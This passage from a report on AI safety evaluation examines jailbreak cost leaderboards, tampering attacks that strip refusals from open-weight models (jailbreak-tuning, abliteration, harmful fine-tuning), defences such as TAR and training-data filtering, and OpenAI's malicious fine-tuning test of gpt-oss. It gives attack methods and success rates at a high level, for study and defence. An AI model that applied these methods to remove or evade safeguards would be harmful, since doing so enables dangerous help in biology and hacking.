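A combination counts in this table if it worked in at least one domain. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because Timm and colleagues' automatic grader missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that humans labeled successful and counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes.

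The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on testing Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Most attackers need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to someone who tries combinations in turn and stops at the first success. For Grok in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average cost of $24. For the same safeguards, the estimated cost to an attacker who stops at the first success is $206 if he screens each combination cheaply before testing it in full, and $954 if he doesn't. The models rank in the same order under the different methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

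The $14,200 is an estimated minimum cost for an attacker, not the amount FAR.AI spent on each model. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and FAR.AI converted that limit into a cost. It is 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker who searches the same way would need to spend at least this much. The figure is the same wherever FAR.AI found none, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

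These costs cover only what the provider charges for the attacker's queries. They leave out the work of building the toolkit, which FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has, and the value of skill. An attacker trying combinations at random on Grok would need about 16 to find one that works, while the red-teamer's choices worked more than three-quarters of the time. An attacker with his experience would save most of the $58, but FAR.AI put no price on the red-teamer's time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the figures measure difficulty and are not market prices.

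The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, the kind that CAISI's automated system searches for. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can work especially well against the most robust models, though they cost much more to run. The clean results for Claude and GPT therefore apply only to fixed attacks. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK's AI Security Institute had broken every leading system it tested, some within 10 minutes and some only after 7 hours. Those were older models, but the record is a reason not to conclude from the clean results that no successful attack exists.

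### What an equal budget makes fair

A single success rate hides how much effort an attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt, the other only on the tenth. An evaluator who allows ten attempts will report 100% for both, but a curve of success against effort would show the tenfold difference.

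Such a curve also lets readers apply the result to the attacker they have in mind. A school worried about bored teenagers can look at the success rate after two or three attempts, and a government worried about organised criminals can look at the rate after many more. If the curves for two models cross, neither model is safer at every level of effort. Cisco's results for Gemma and Phi-4 suggest such a crossing, and an evaluator who published only one point from each curve would have unknowingly favoured one model.

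Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted attack success against computation for ten small open-weight models under three attacks. They counted the arithmetic done by the target model, by any model that helps the attacker, and by the grader. After ten attempts with an attack that rewrites the request, the success rates were 99% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5 and 97% for a version 14 times its size. These similar rates hide a difference in effort, since reaching a 50% success rate took 2.5 times as much computation on the larger version.

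Evaluators can use an equal number of attempts to compare models fairly under the same attack, but not to compare different attacks, because some need more computation per attempt than others. On the larger Qwen2.5 model, an attack that calculates its wording from the model's weights needed over 17 times as much computation to reach 50% as one that fills in ready-made templates.

Comparing models at equal computation can also mislead, because a larger model does more arithmetic to produce each answer and so can look more robust even if it refuses no more often. This must account for some of the 2.5-fold difference between the two Qwen models. Comparing them at equal spending has a similar flaw. FAR.AI multiplies the number of queries by the provider's price, so a company that doubled its prices would double its model's measured cost to jailbreak without improving any safeguard.

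Evaluators with a fixed budget must also choose which attack to use it on. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The training cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of the attack based on the weights from 36% to 67%. An evaluator who ran only one of these attacks could have concluded that the training worked or that it backfired, depending on the attack. Across all three attacks, the best success rate fell from 98% to 83%, so the training helped, but less than the rewriting attack alone suggests.

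Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by separately publishing the number of attempts, the length of the answers and the cost of each attempt. Readers can then convert the results into whichever unit suits them.

### Whether the cost of prompting matters for open weights

FAR.AI's leaderboard has no open-weight models. FAR.AI could have measured the cost of jailbreaking one by prompting, but the result would mean something different than it does for a closed model, because anyone with the weights can tamper with the model instead.

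Let P be the cost of finding a working jailbreak and T the cost of removing the safeguards, or of getting a copy from which someone else has removed them. A person with the weights can choose whichever is cheaper, so the safeguards cost him

min(P, T)

Attackers normally can't tamper with a closed model, so every increase in P makes their task harder. For an open-weight model, the attacker's cost stops rising once P exceeds T. Tampering with Larch, the invented model described earlier, costs $60. If its developer raises P from $58 to $14,200, the attacker's cost rises only from $58 to $60. The same increase would make a closed model about 245 times as expensive to attack.

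If tampering takes a lot of effort or damages the model, an attacker may prefer an easy jailbreak. But once somebody publishes a good altered copy, other attackers need to do little more than download it, as with the two builds that Tech Against Terrorism tested.

Prompting is also cheaper on a private copy. To confirm that a jailbreak is universal, FAR.AI's hypothetical attacker sends about 100 dangerous requests. On a company's service, staff or automatic monitors may notice and close his account. FAR.AI's prices leave out that risk, so attacking Grok probably costs more than the leaderboard suggests. The owner of a private copy has no account to lose and pays only for hardware and electricity. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed an hour or less on a single graphics card to run their less compute-intensive attacks on 200 requests, with up to ten attempts at each. Their models were small, and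 a leading open-weight model would need far more equipment.

FAR.AI used open-weight models for work that closed models often refused. A jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted the harmful requests for its test and wrote the harmful answers from which FAR.AI built its grading rubrics. Three other open-weight models then rated many of the requests, because closed models frequently declined to. This was legitimate research, but a malicious user whom Claude refuses can switch models just as easily.

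Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. People who use an open-weight model through an employer's installation or a commercial service can usually only prompt it, so the relevant measure is how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards by prompting. People with private copies can also change the model's weights, so evaluators have to measure the effort that takes as well.

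## Testing a model after its weights have been changed

In a tampering test, evaluators alter a model as an attacker with access to its weights might, then measure how it behaves. They have to choose a model, a class of modification and a budget. The main classes are further training on harmful material, further training on harmless material, and interference with the model's internal activity while it runs. The budget limits how much the evaluators can do to the model, and they can measure it in training steps, amount of text, computing time or money. In one training step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training software adjusts the weights slightly.

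After changing the weights, evaluators measure harmful compliance, usually with a request set and a grader like those in a jailbreak test. They also measure general ability, for example with an exam in many subjects. Suppose an evaluator trains Larch, the invented model from earlier, until it answers all 200 harmful requests, but the training damages it so badly that it can no longer explain a simple recipe. Counting refusals would make the attack look like a complete success, even though the model would be useless to an attacker. An exam score alone wouldn't show whether the model still refuses.

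Let A(c, B) be the set of altered copies that someone can make from model m with modifications of class c and a budget of B. If S is a copy's score for harmful compliance and U its score for general ability, the evaluators are looking for

max S(m′) over all m′ in A(c, B) with U(m′) ≥ (1 − d) U(m)

where d is the largest loss of ability they allow. The model's tamper resistance is the smallest B at which this maximum reaches a chosen level of harm. It depends on c, d and the chosen level as well as on the model, so two evaluators can honestly report very different resistance for the same safeguard.

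OpenAI is one of the few developers to have published a tampering test. It retrained gpt-oss until the model refused almost no unsafe requests, and found that this could leave the model's scores on general benchmarks intact.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Sixteen were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Half of these were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and half had been trained further to follow instructions. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

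Two of the attacks train the model on harmless material, as a business might when adapting it. Six train it on harmful material. These include retraining all the weights, training a small add-on instead (which takes less computing power), training in several languages, and three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines further training with a jailbreak. The ninth attack manipulates the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

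An attack can fail because the evaluator chose poor settings for it. Hossain and colleagues therefore had a program try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all. For each pairing, they kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, the measure from 0 to 1 that combines refusal, specificity and convincingness. They considered only trials in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. A model that began at 45% could fall no lower than 40.5%.

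The limit on lost ability makes a large difference. Without it, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on the exam, down from 59%. Each question has ten options, so guessing would earn about 10%. That version seldom refused, but it had lost most of the ability that would make its help useful.

The limit is imprecise because Hossain and colleagues used only 560 exam questions. For a model that scores 45%, that gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, nearly as much as the loss they allowed. Asking the same questions before and after an attack reduces the error, but some trials close to the limit probably still fell on the wrong side of it. General knowledge is also an indirect measure of the skill an attacker wants. An attacker might accept a model that can no longer answer questions about history and law if it can still answer questions about chemistry.

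### What happened to the ordinary models

All 21 models were vulnerable to at least one attack. Their worst-case scores were all above 0.74, and those of the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 models and averaged 0.84. Retraining all the weights on harmful material averaged 0.82, so an attacker who did not know about jailbreak-tuning would have done almost as well.

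Harmless training also raised the scores, though much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after it and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

The smallest models ended with lower scores, but this does not show that they were more resistant. After malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 0.76, and the one with 8 billion averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests), but the smaller model gave vaguer and less convincing answers. A base model's score is also hard to interpret because, before tampering, the model may continue the request instead of answering it. Part of the rise in its score can therefore come from learning to answer questions at all.

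Training a model to follow instructions had no consistent effect on its resistance. The instruction-following versions of Qwen3 ended with lower scores than the base versions, while Llama's ended with higher scores.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a press release about the study, is right that the researchers could tamper with all 21 models. But "leading" is a stretch, because the models are far smaller than today's frontier open-weight models, and five are variants of one Llama. Still, nothing in the results suggests that larger models are harder to tamper with. In a smaller trial, Hossain and colleagues trained two larger models on harmful material. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the same attack.

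### What added defences changed

The five defended versions of Llama did little better than the undefended one. One defence, CRL, trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones. The model trained with it scored 0.85 on average after malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. CRL did help against accidental weakening of safeguards, since harmless training raised the score to only 0.26, compared with 0.35 without the defence.

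TAR, which simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so part of this protection was real. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on the exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but when Hossain and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers whatever their format, the TAR model's score rose only to 24%.

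Few developers would release a model that had lost half its exam score in return for this much protection. The loss also makes harm harder to measure, because the 10% limit applied to the TAR model's already reduced score. A model that knows less tends to give less convincing harmful answers even when it complies.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. Four left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to under 10%, yet the average harm score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

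The result for CTRL may be unfair to its designers, because a model the evaluators trained on the same mixture of data without CTRL's special procedure did just as badly on the exam. The data or the settings may have caused the low scores, and a more careful implementation might preserve more of the model's ability. Evaluators risk this kind of mistake whenever they rebuild someone else's defence, though designers who test their own may do so too gently.

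### Why a defence can pass its designers' tests and fail in others'

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to prove robust in the paper's red-team tests. That claim can be true while TAR fails in TamperBench, because it covers only the attacks that the designers tried. Designers naturally test a defence against attacks similar to those they built it to withstand, but an outsider has no reason to limit testing to those attacks.

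Hossain and colleagues showed how much the range matters by testing two defences against both a strong attack and a deliberately weakened one, closer to what some of the designers had in mind. They first tuned each defence's settings against the weak attack. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster cut the score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which could have looked like a nearly complete success if they had tested only the weak attack. Under the strong attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, with or without this tuning.

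The choice of ability test can also hide how much a defence harms a model's abilities. T-Vaccine measured how well a model performed after further training on a useful task. It did not set out to measure performance before that training, and TamperBench found that models defended with T-Vaccine had already lost most of their exam score by then.

Researchers keep finding similar failures, as in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). According to Casper and colleagues, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences have withstood only several hundred training steps when other researchers tested them.

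Part of that contrast may come from differences in units. If each step uses ten examples, 300 steps amount to 3,000 examples, which falls within the range that designers claim. Units can't explain all of the contrast, because many defences failed within dozens of steps. Anyone comparing a claim with an independent result should first check that both count the same thing.

TamperBench is biased in the other direction, because the highest of 40 scores tends to be too high by chance (the winner's curse), but this effect is far too small to explain the difference between 0.07 and 0.82.

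### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the model never learned the dangerous subject, the attacker has to train it on that subject, which requires suitable material as well as computing time. Filtering that subject out of the training data is the main alternative to defences added afterwards.

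In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed between 8% and 9.5% of documents, many of them harmless. A less strict filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a further check. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

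O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous. A model can raise its score on such tests without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the public version, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. They therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also used a separate test that scores each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives.

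The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated ability. Further training on harmless, unrelated text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, the best of the other defences. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Attacks that manipulated the models' internal activity worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the other test.

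The models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public test, only four points above the score from always choosing the longest answer. A more capable model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the biology left in its training data. Nobody has publicly repeated the experiment at the scale of the leading open-weight models.

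Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also found that filtering did better than a defence added after training, but the margin was much smaller when they removed whole documents. They removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in, from smaller models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared filtering with unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose a subject. In the largest model, an attacker needed 1.5 times as much text to restore the knowledge after document filtering as after unlearning. When Rathi and Radford instead cut out individual medical words and phrases, the attacker needed 13 times as much text as after unlearning. The large advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering documents therefore may not carry over to other subjects, models and measures.

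### The contrary result for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reduced several biology-related sets of training data by about half, then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose data had not been reduced this way. The two performed similarly on general benchmarks. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology once neither model refused to answer, but it did not.

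OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini is good evidence that a developer can't rely on a modest reduction in biology data, but it is weak evidence against thorough removal. A model that sees half as many biology documents can still learn biology from the rest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, tried to remove the target material altogether. OpenAI also applied a separate filter for hazardous content to gpt-oss, but the comparison was about the halved data. Casper and colleagues therefore read the result too broadly when they cite it as a case in which filtering was ineffective.

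OpenAI also infers, more hopefully, that an attacker may not gain much by adding more biology data, since halving it did so little harm. This may hold for general biology, which the model's training data already covered at length. The result is weaker evidence about a narrow subject missing from that data, where a small amount of new text could make more difference.

### What filtering cannot protect against

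A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A user with the right paper, or a search tool that can find it, can therefore supply much of what the filter removed.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the information could read it without the model's help, but someone who doesn't understand a paper may need a model to explain it. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model with little knowledge of a subject searches less well than one with more, as is true of people, but they know of no test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering would still offer some protection on long tasks,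 where the user doesn't know which papers are needed.

Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, so adding it to filtering protected against attackers who supplied them in a prompt but did not train the model. Further training let the models use the summaries again, and no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both trained the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also works poorly against some kinds of harm. A model needs specific facts to help with a biological weapon, but it can be abusive without special knowledge, and filters aimed at toxic text have had mixed results. Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same information. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. A developer that removed everything useful to attackers would probably make the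 model much worse at protecting computers.

### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Casper and colleagues list steps, tokens, computing power and effort among the measures researchers use for tampering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows how much can depend on which measure is used. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, used some of the removed documents to push the model away from predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed before the model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for their largest model, which has about a billion parameters.

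| Defence | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Removing medical words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The improvement is impressive, and it grew with model size, from about threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 20 novels, or 0.01% of the model's original training text. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that a small amount of training defeated every method they tested.

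The ranking also depended on how recovery was measured. The suppressed model needed nine times as many training tokens as the model without medical words and phrases to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text. After further training, however, the two did about equally well on medical questions, which should matter more to an attacker who wants answers.

Different criteria for a successful attack probably also explain why two studies of filtered models seem to contradict each other. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood about 300 million tokens of further training, while Glarou and Jaggi found that 0.1 million tokens, 3,000 times fewer, were enough for a filtered model to match an unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi trained the filtered model on the same type of medical article they used to test it, but gave the unfiltered model no such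 extra training. The filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning the style of medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, which requires facts. The studies also covered different subjects and used models of different sizes, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Even a correct count of steps is a poor guide to cost. If an attacker pays D for suitable data and k for each training step, B steps cost him

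D + kB

Suppose the data costs $20,000 and each step costs one cent. A safeguard that withstands 10,000 steps instead of 300 raises the attacker's total cost from $20,003 to $20,100. If someone has already published the data, the cost rises from $3 to $100. The safeguard withstands 33 times as many steps, but the total cost depends almost entirely on whether the attacker has to assemble the data.

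These invented prices are fairly close to the real ones. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two graphics processors for their longest attacks, which would cost around $100 if each processor cost $3 an hour. They think data may be the real obstacle, and note that the collection they used, together with its test questions and similar material on other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous data might be even harder to assemble. But they concede that nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

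### Whether removable safeguards are worth measuring

One could object that this measurement is pointless because enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues accept this, and also that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. "Minutes" looks too low for the model in *Deep Ignorance*, which needed well over an hour per thousand steps, but the cost is about right. If the first attacker publishes the altered model, others can use it without paying for the training.

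Defenders of these tests reply that some safeguards are much harder to remove than others. Removing one might require only a rented computer, while removing another might require a specialist and a large collection of rare documents. Removing a third might leave the attacker with a model too damaged to use. Casper and colleagues therefore set such defences the modest aim of making harmful training sufficiently burdensome. A greater burden can reduce the number of people able to alter the model and delay the first altered copy, even if it never stops the most determined group.

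The objection holds against most defences built on refusals. An attacker needs no rare knowledge to restore a model's willingness to help, and the differences in how much training it takes to break these defences are too small to deter anyone who means to cause serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can run 100 training steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run several thousand. A developer therefore gains little security by raising the number of steps needed from 300 to 3,000.

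If dangerous material was filtered out of a model's training data, an attacker may have to find or create it. It is not known whether that is a serious obstacle, and tampering tests are the only way to find out. Evaluators could vary the quality and amount of the data they use, then record how much of the dangerous skill returns. So far, most have started with a good dataset and counted training steps or tokens, which leaves out the expense of obtaining the data, possibly the attacker's largest.

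The objection also assumes that all tampering is deliberate. A hospital that trains a model on its own records does not want to remove the model's refusals, and would benefit from a safeguard that survives the training. Modest resistance is useful in this case because nobody is searching for the settings that defeat it. CRL's lower score after harmless training would give such a hospital a reason to consider it, although CRL does nothing to stop a malicious user.

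Tampering tests also protect people from false assurances. Without independent tests, a government might have approved a model's release because its developer claimed it could withstand thousands of training steps. Saad Hossain, who led the TamperBench study, said in a University of Waterloo press release that today's defences do not appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model will stay safe if someone modifies it. If a model is protected only by trained refusals, its developer should assume that someone will remove them and decide whether to release it based on what it can do without them.

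## Measuring what a model can do without its safeguards

An attacker who gets past a model's refusals gets only the help the model can give, so evaluators also have to measure how well it can do dangerous tasks.

Refusals can hide a model's skill, because capability tests normally give them no credit. One of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Gryphon Free Response, asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI trained to comply and to do well in biology scored higher than the experts.

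Suppose a model could correctly answer a share k of the questions and refuses a share r, and that its refusals fall evenly on questions it can and can't answer. Its score is then

(1 − r)k

A model that could answer 60% of the questions but refuses 90% of them scores 6%, the same as a model that refuses none but can answer only 6%.

Evaluators can get past refusals by training them away, using a jailbreak, or asking harmless questions that require the same skills. Training is the most thorough method. Jailbreaks are quicker, but CAISI found that they often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a jailbroken model may seem less capable than it is. Harmless questions rarely prompt refusals, but evaluators must assume that a model that answers them well would also be good at the harmful task.

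### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI used all three methods in its August 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. For what it called malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. It assumed this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

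OpenAI first trained the model by rewarding it for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none. The company then trained one version on biology, with specialist data and practice in using a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. The first step exposes skills the model already has, while the second step may add new ones. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. OpenAI kept the altered models private.

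OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also compared the altered versions with o3, a closed model that it had judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology comparisons, it used a version of o3 without refusals.

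### The biology results

The table shows OpenAI's four main biology tests. Some of the expert scores come from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's technical report on the release.

| Test | Task | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts and about level with the other open models |
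| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (80th percentile) | Above this score and one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix an error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median) | Below the experts and slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures that experts have used themselves | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and clearly above the other open models |

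In OpenAI's own tests, the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on everything except Tacit Knowledge, so "below o3" is a fair summary, though the margin was not large on every test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a browser.

OpenAI did not put the other open models through malicious fine-tuning. It used jailbreaks to get past their refusals and gave them no browser in its main tests. Equal treatment would probably have raised their scores and narrowed gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens OpenAI's claim that the release added little to what attackers already have. When the released gpt-oss also had no browser, another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

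### The hacking results

To test hacking ability, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 of these and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, the altered model scored only three percentage points below o3 on them. The difference between the altered and original versions of gpt-oss was within the margin of error, so the training may have had no effect.

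OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack. None of them, including o3, completed the attack on any network without hints.

The gain was small partly because gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so OpenAI had no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model did not use it 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general problems that more training on hacking did little to correct, such as misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling tools, and abandoning promising approaches.

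OpenAI also tried other ways to raise the score, such as training the model on successful solutions and having it choose between several possible next steps. None added more than four points. Repeated attempts looked more promising. OpenAI fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws on his own machine might well make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on somebody else's live network would probably attract attention.

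### How the study supported the release

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also judged the marginal risk to be small, meaning that the release would add little to what existing models already made possible.

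The relative argument depends on which models other companies have released. OpenAI started with DeepSeek as its main comparison, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the work. Their release reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss even though gpt-oss itself hadn't changed. OpenAI acknowledges that this reasoning could allow a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, to reach a dangerous level. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well.

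Outsiders can't fully check whether gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's limit. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and it considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. The review led to some improvements, including more training on laboratory procedures and a correction to ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overstated the models' skill.

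OpenAI did not publish the scores that would count as High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. This matters because o3 had already beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests fixing laboratory procedures. Readers can see that gpt-oss did worse than experts on that test, but not how much better it would have had to do for OpenAI to withhold it. METR also sent its account to OpenAI for approval before publishing it, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

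The study is now mainly useful as an example of how to run such a test, because newer systems are more capable than the ones it compared. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable model from a Chinese developer. In July 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released after o3. The gpt-oss results cannot show what malicious fine-tuning would do to a model as capable as GLM-5.2.

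Later studies of this kind remain rare. CAISI did not test altered versions of GLM-5.2. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) extends the idea to models that work with biological sequences, and considers an attacker who trains such a model further on public data. Evaluators of the leading open-weight language models could follow OpenAI's example, but few outside groups have a comparable budget or training software.

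### The gap between a model and its stripped copy

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, free software from FAR.AI, offers a measurement that takes fewer resources. It measures the safety gap, which is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The researchers measured this gap in two model families from 2024, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

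They removed the refusals by abliteration or by training each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then used two separate sets of questions. One set contains open-ended dangerous requests and shows how often the model complies. The other contains harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects and shows how much the model knows. If c is the compliance rate and a the accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, the researchers estimate dangerous capability as

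E = c × a

To stop refusals from lowering a model's score, the evaluators count the option with the highest probability under the model, out of four, as its answer, even if the model would have refused to reply.

The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Stripping hardly changed accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. If c₀ and c₁ are the compliance rates before and after stripping, the gap is therefore roughly

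a(c₁ − c₀)

With 5% and 95% for every size, this calculation gives 0.50 for the smallest Llama model and 0.77 for the largest. The difference comes from the larger model's greater knowledge, since the calculation treats safeguards as equally easy to remove at every size.

With the safeguards in place, E stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models, whatever their size. An evaluator who tested only the originals would have seen almost no sign that larger models were more dangerous, which is the best argument for also testing copies with the safeguards removed. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

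The result for the largest model is less certain than the rest. The toolkit could not handle a model of that size on the researchers' machines, so they trained a compressed copy separately and did not try abliteration on it. All the models are now old, with ordinary refusal training and no special defences against tampering. The trend probably still holds for newer models protected in the same way, but the exact figures may not.

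### What multiple-choice questions leave out

A model can get some answers right by guessing, so an E of 0.77 does not mean that it would give an attacker correct help 77% of the time. A model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25, because random guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. Guessing can do even better on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public version of the test, only nine points below the smallest Llama model.

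Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the model is equally accurate on the requests it answers and those it refuses. If a model answers five of ten dangerous requests and knows enough to answer five correctly, multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.25. But if the model refuses exactly the five it knows about, it gives no correct help, and if it answers exactly those five, the true figure is 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy and may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones.

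A multiple-choice test can also miss damage to the model. Training the Llama models to stop refusing typically lowered the quality of their answers to open-ended trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points but barely changed their multiple-choice accuracy. An attacker who wanted written explanations would notice this loss immediately. Abliteration did not cause a similar loss.

Recognising a correct answer is easier than working one out. In OpenAI's biology tests, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge but scored below the median expert when it had to explain, in its own words, how to fix a failed procedure. The tests cover different material, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone trying to make something in a laboratory would repeatedly need help fixing failed procedures, and a high multiple-choice score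 is weak evidence that a model can provide it.

Even a very good written test can't show whether someone could use a model's advice successfully in a laboratory. A novice might misunderstand correct advice or lack the manual skill to follow it. Knowledge tests are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it, because a model that can't recognise the right answers is unlikely to guide anyone through the work.

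### What Kimi K3 could do

Evaluators can test a model's hacking skill by watching it attempt actual hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
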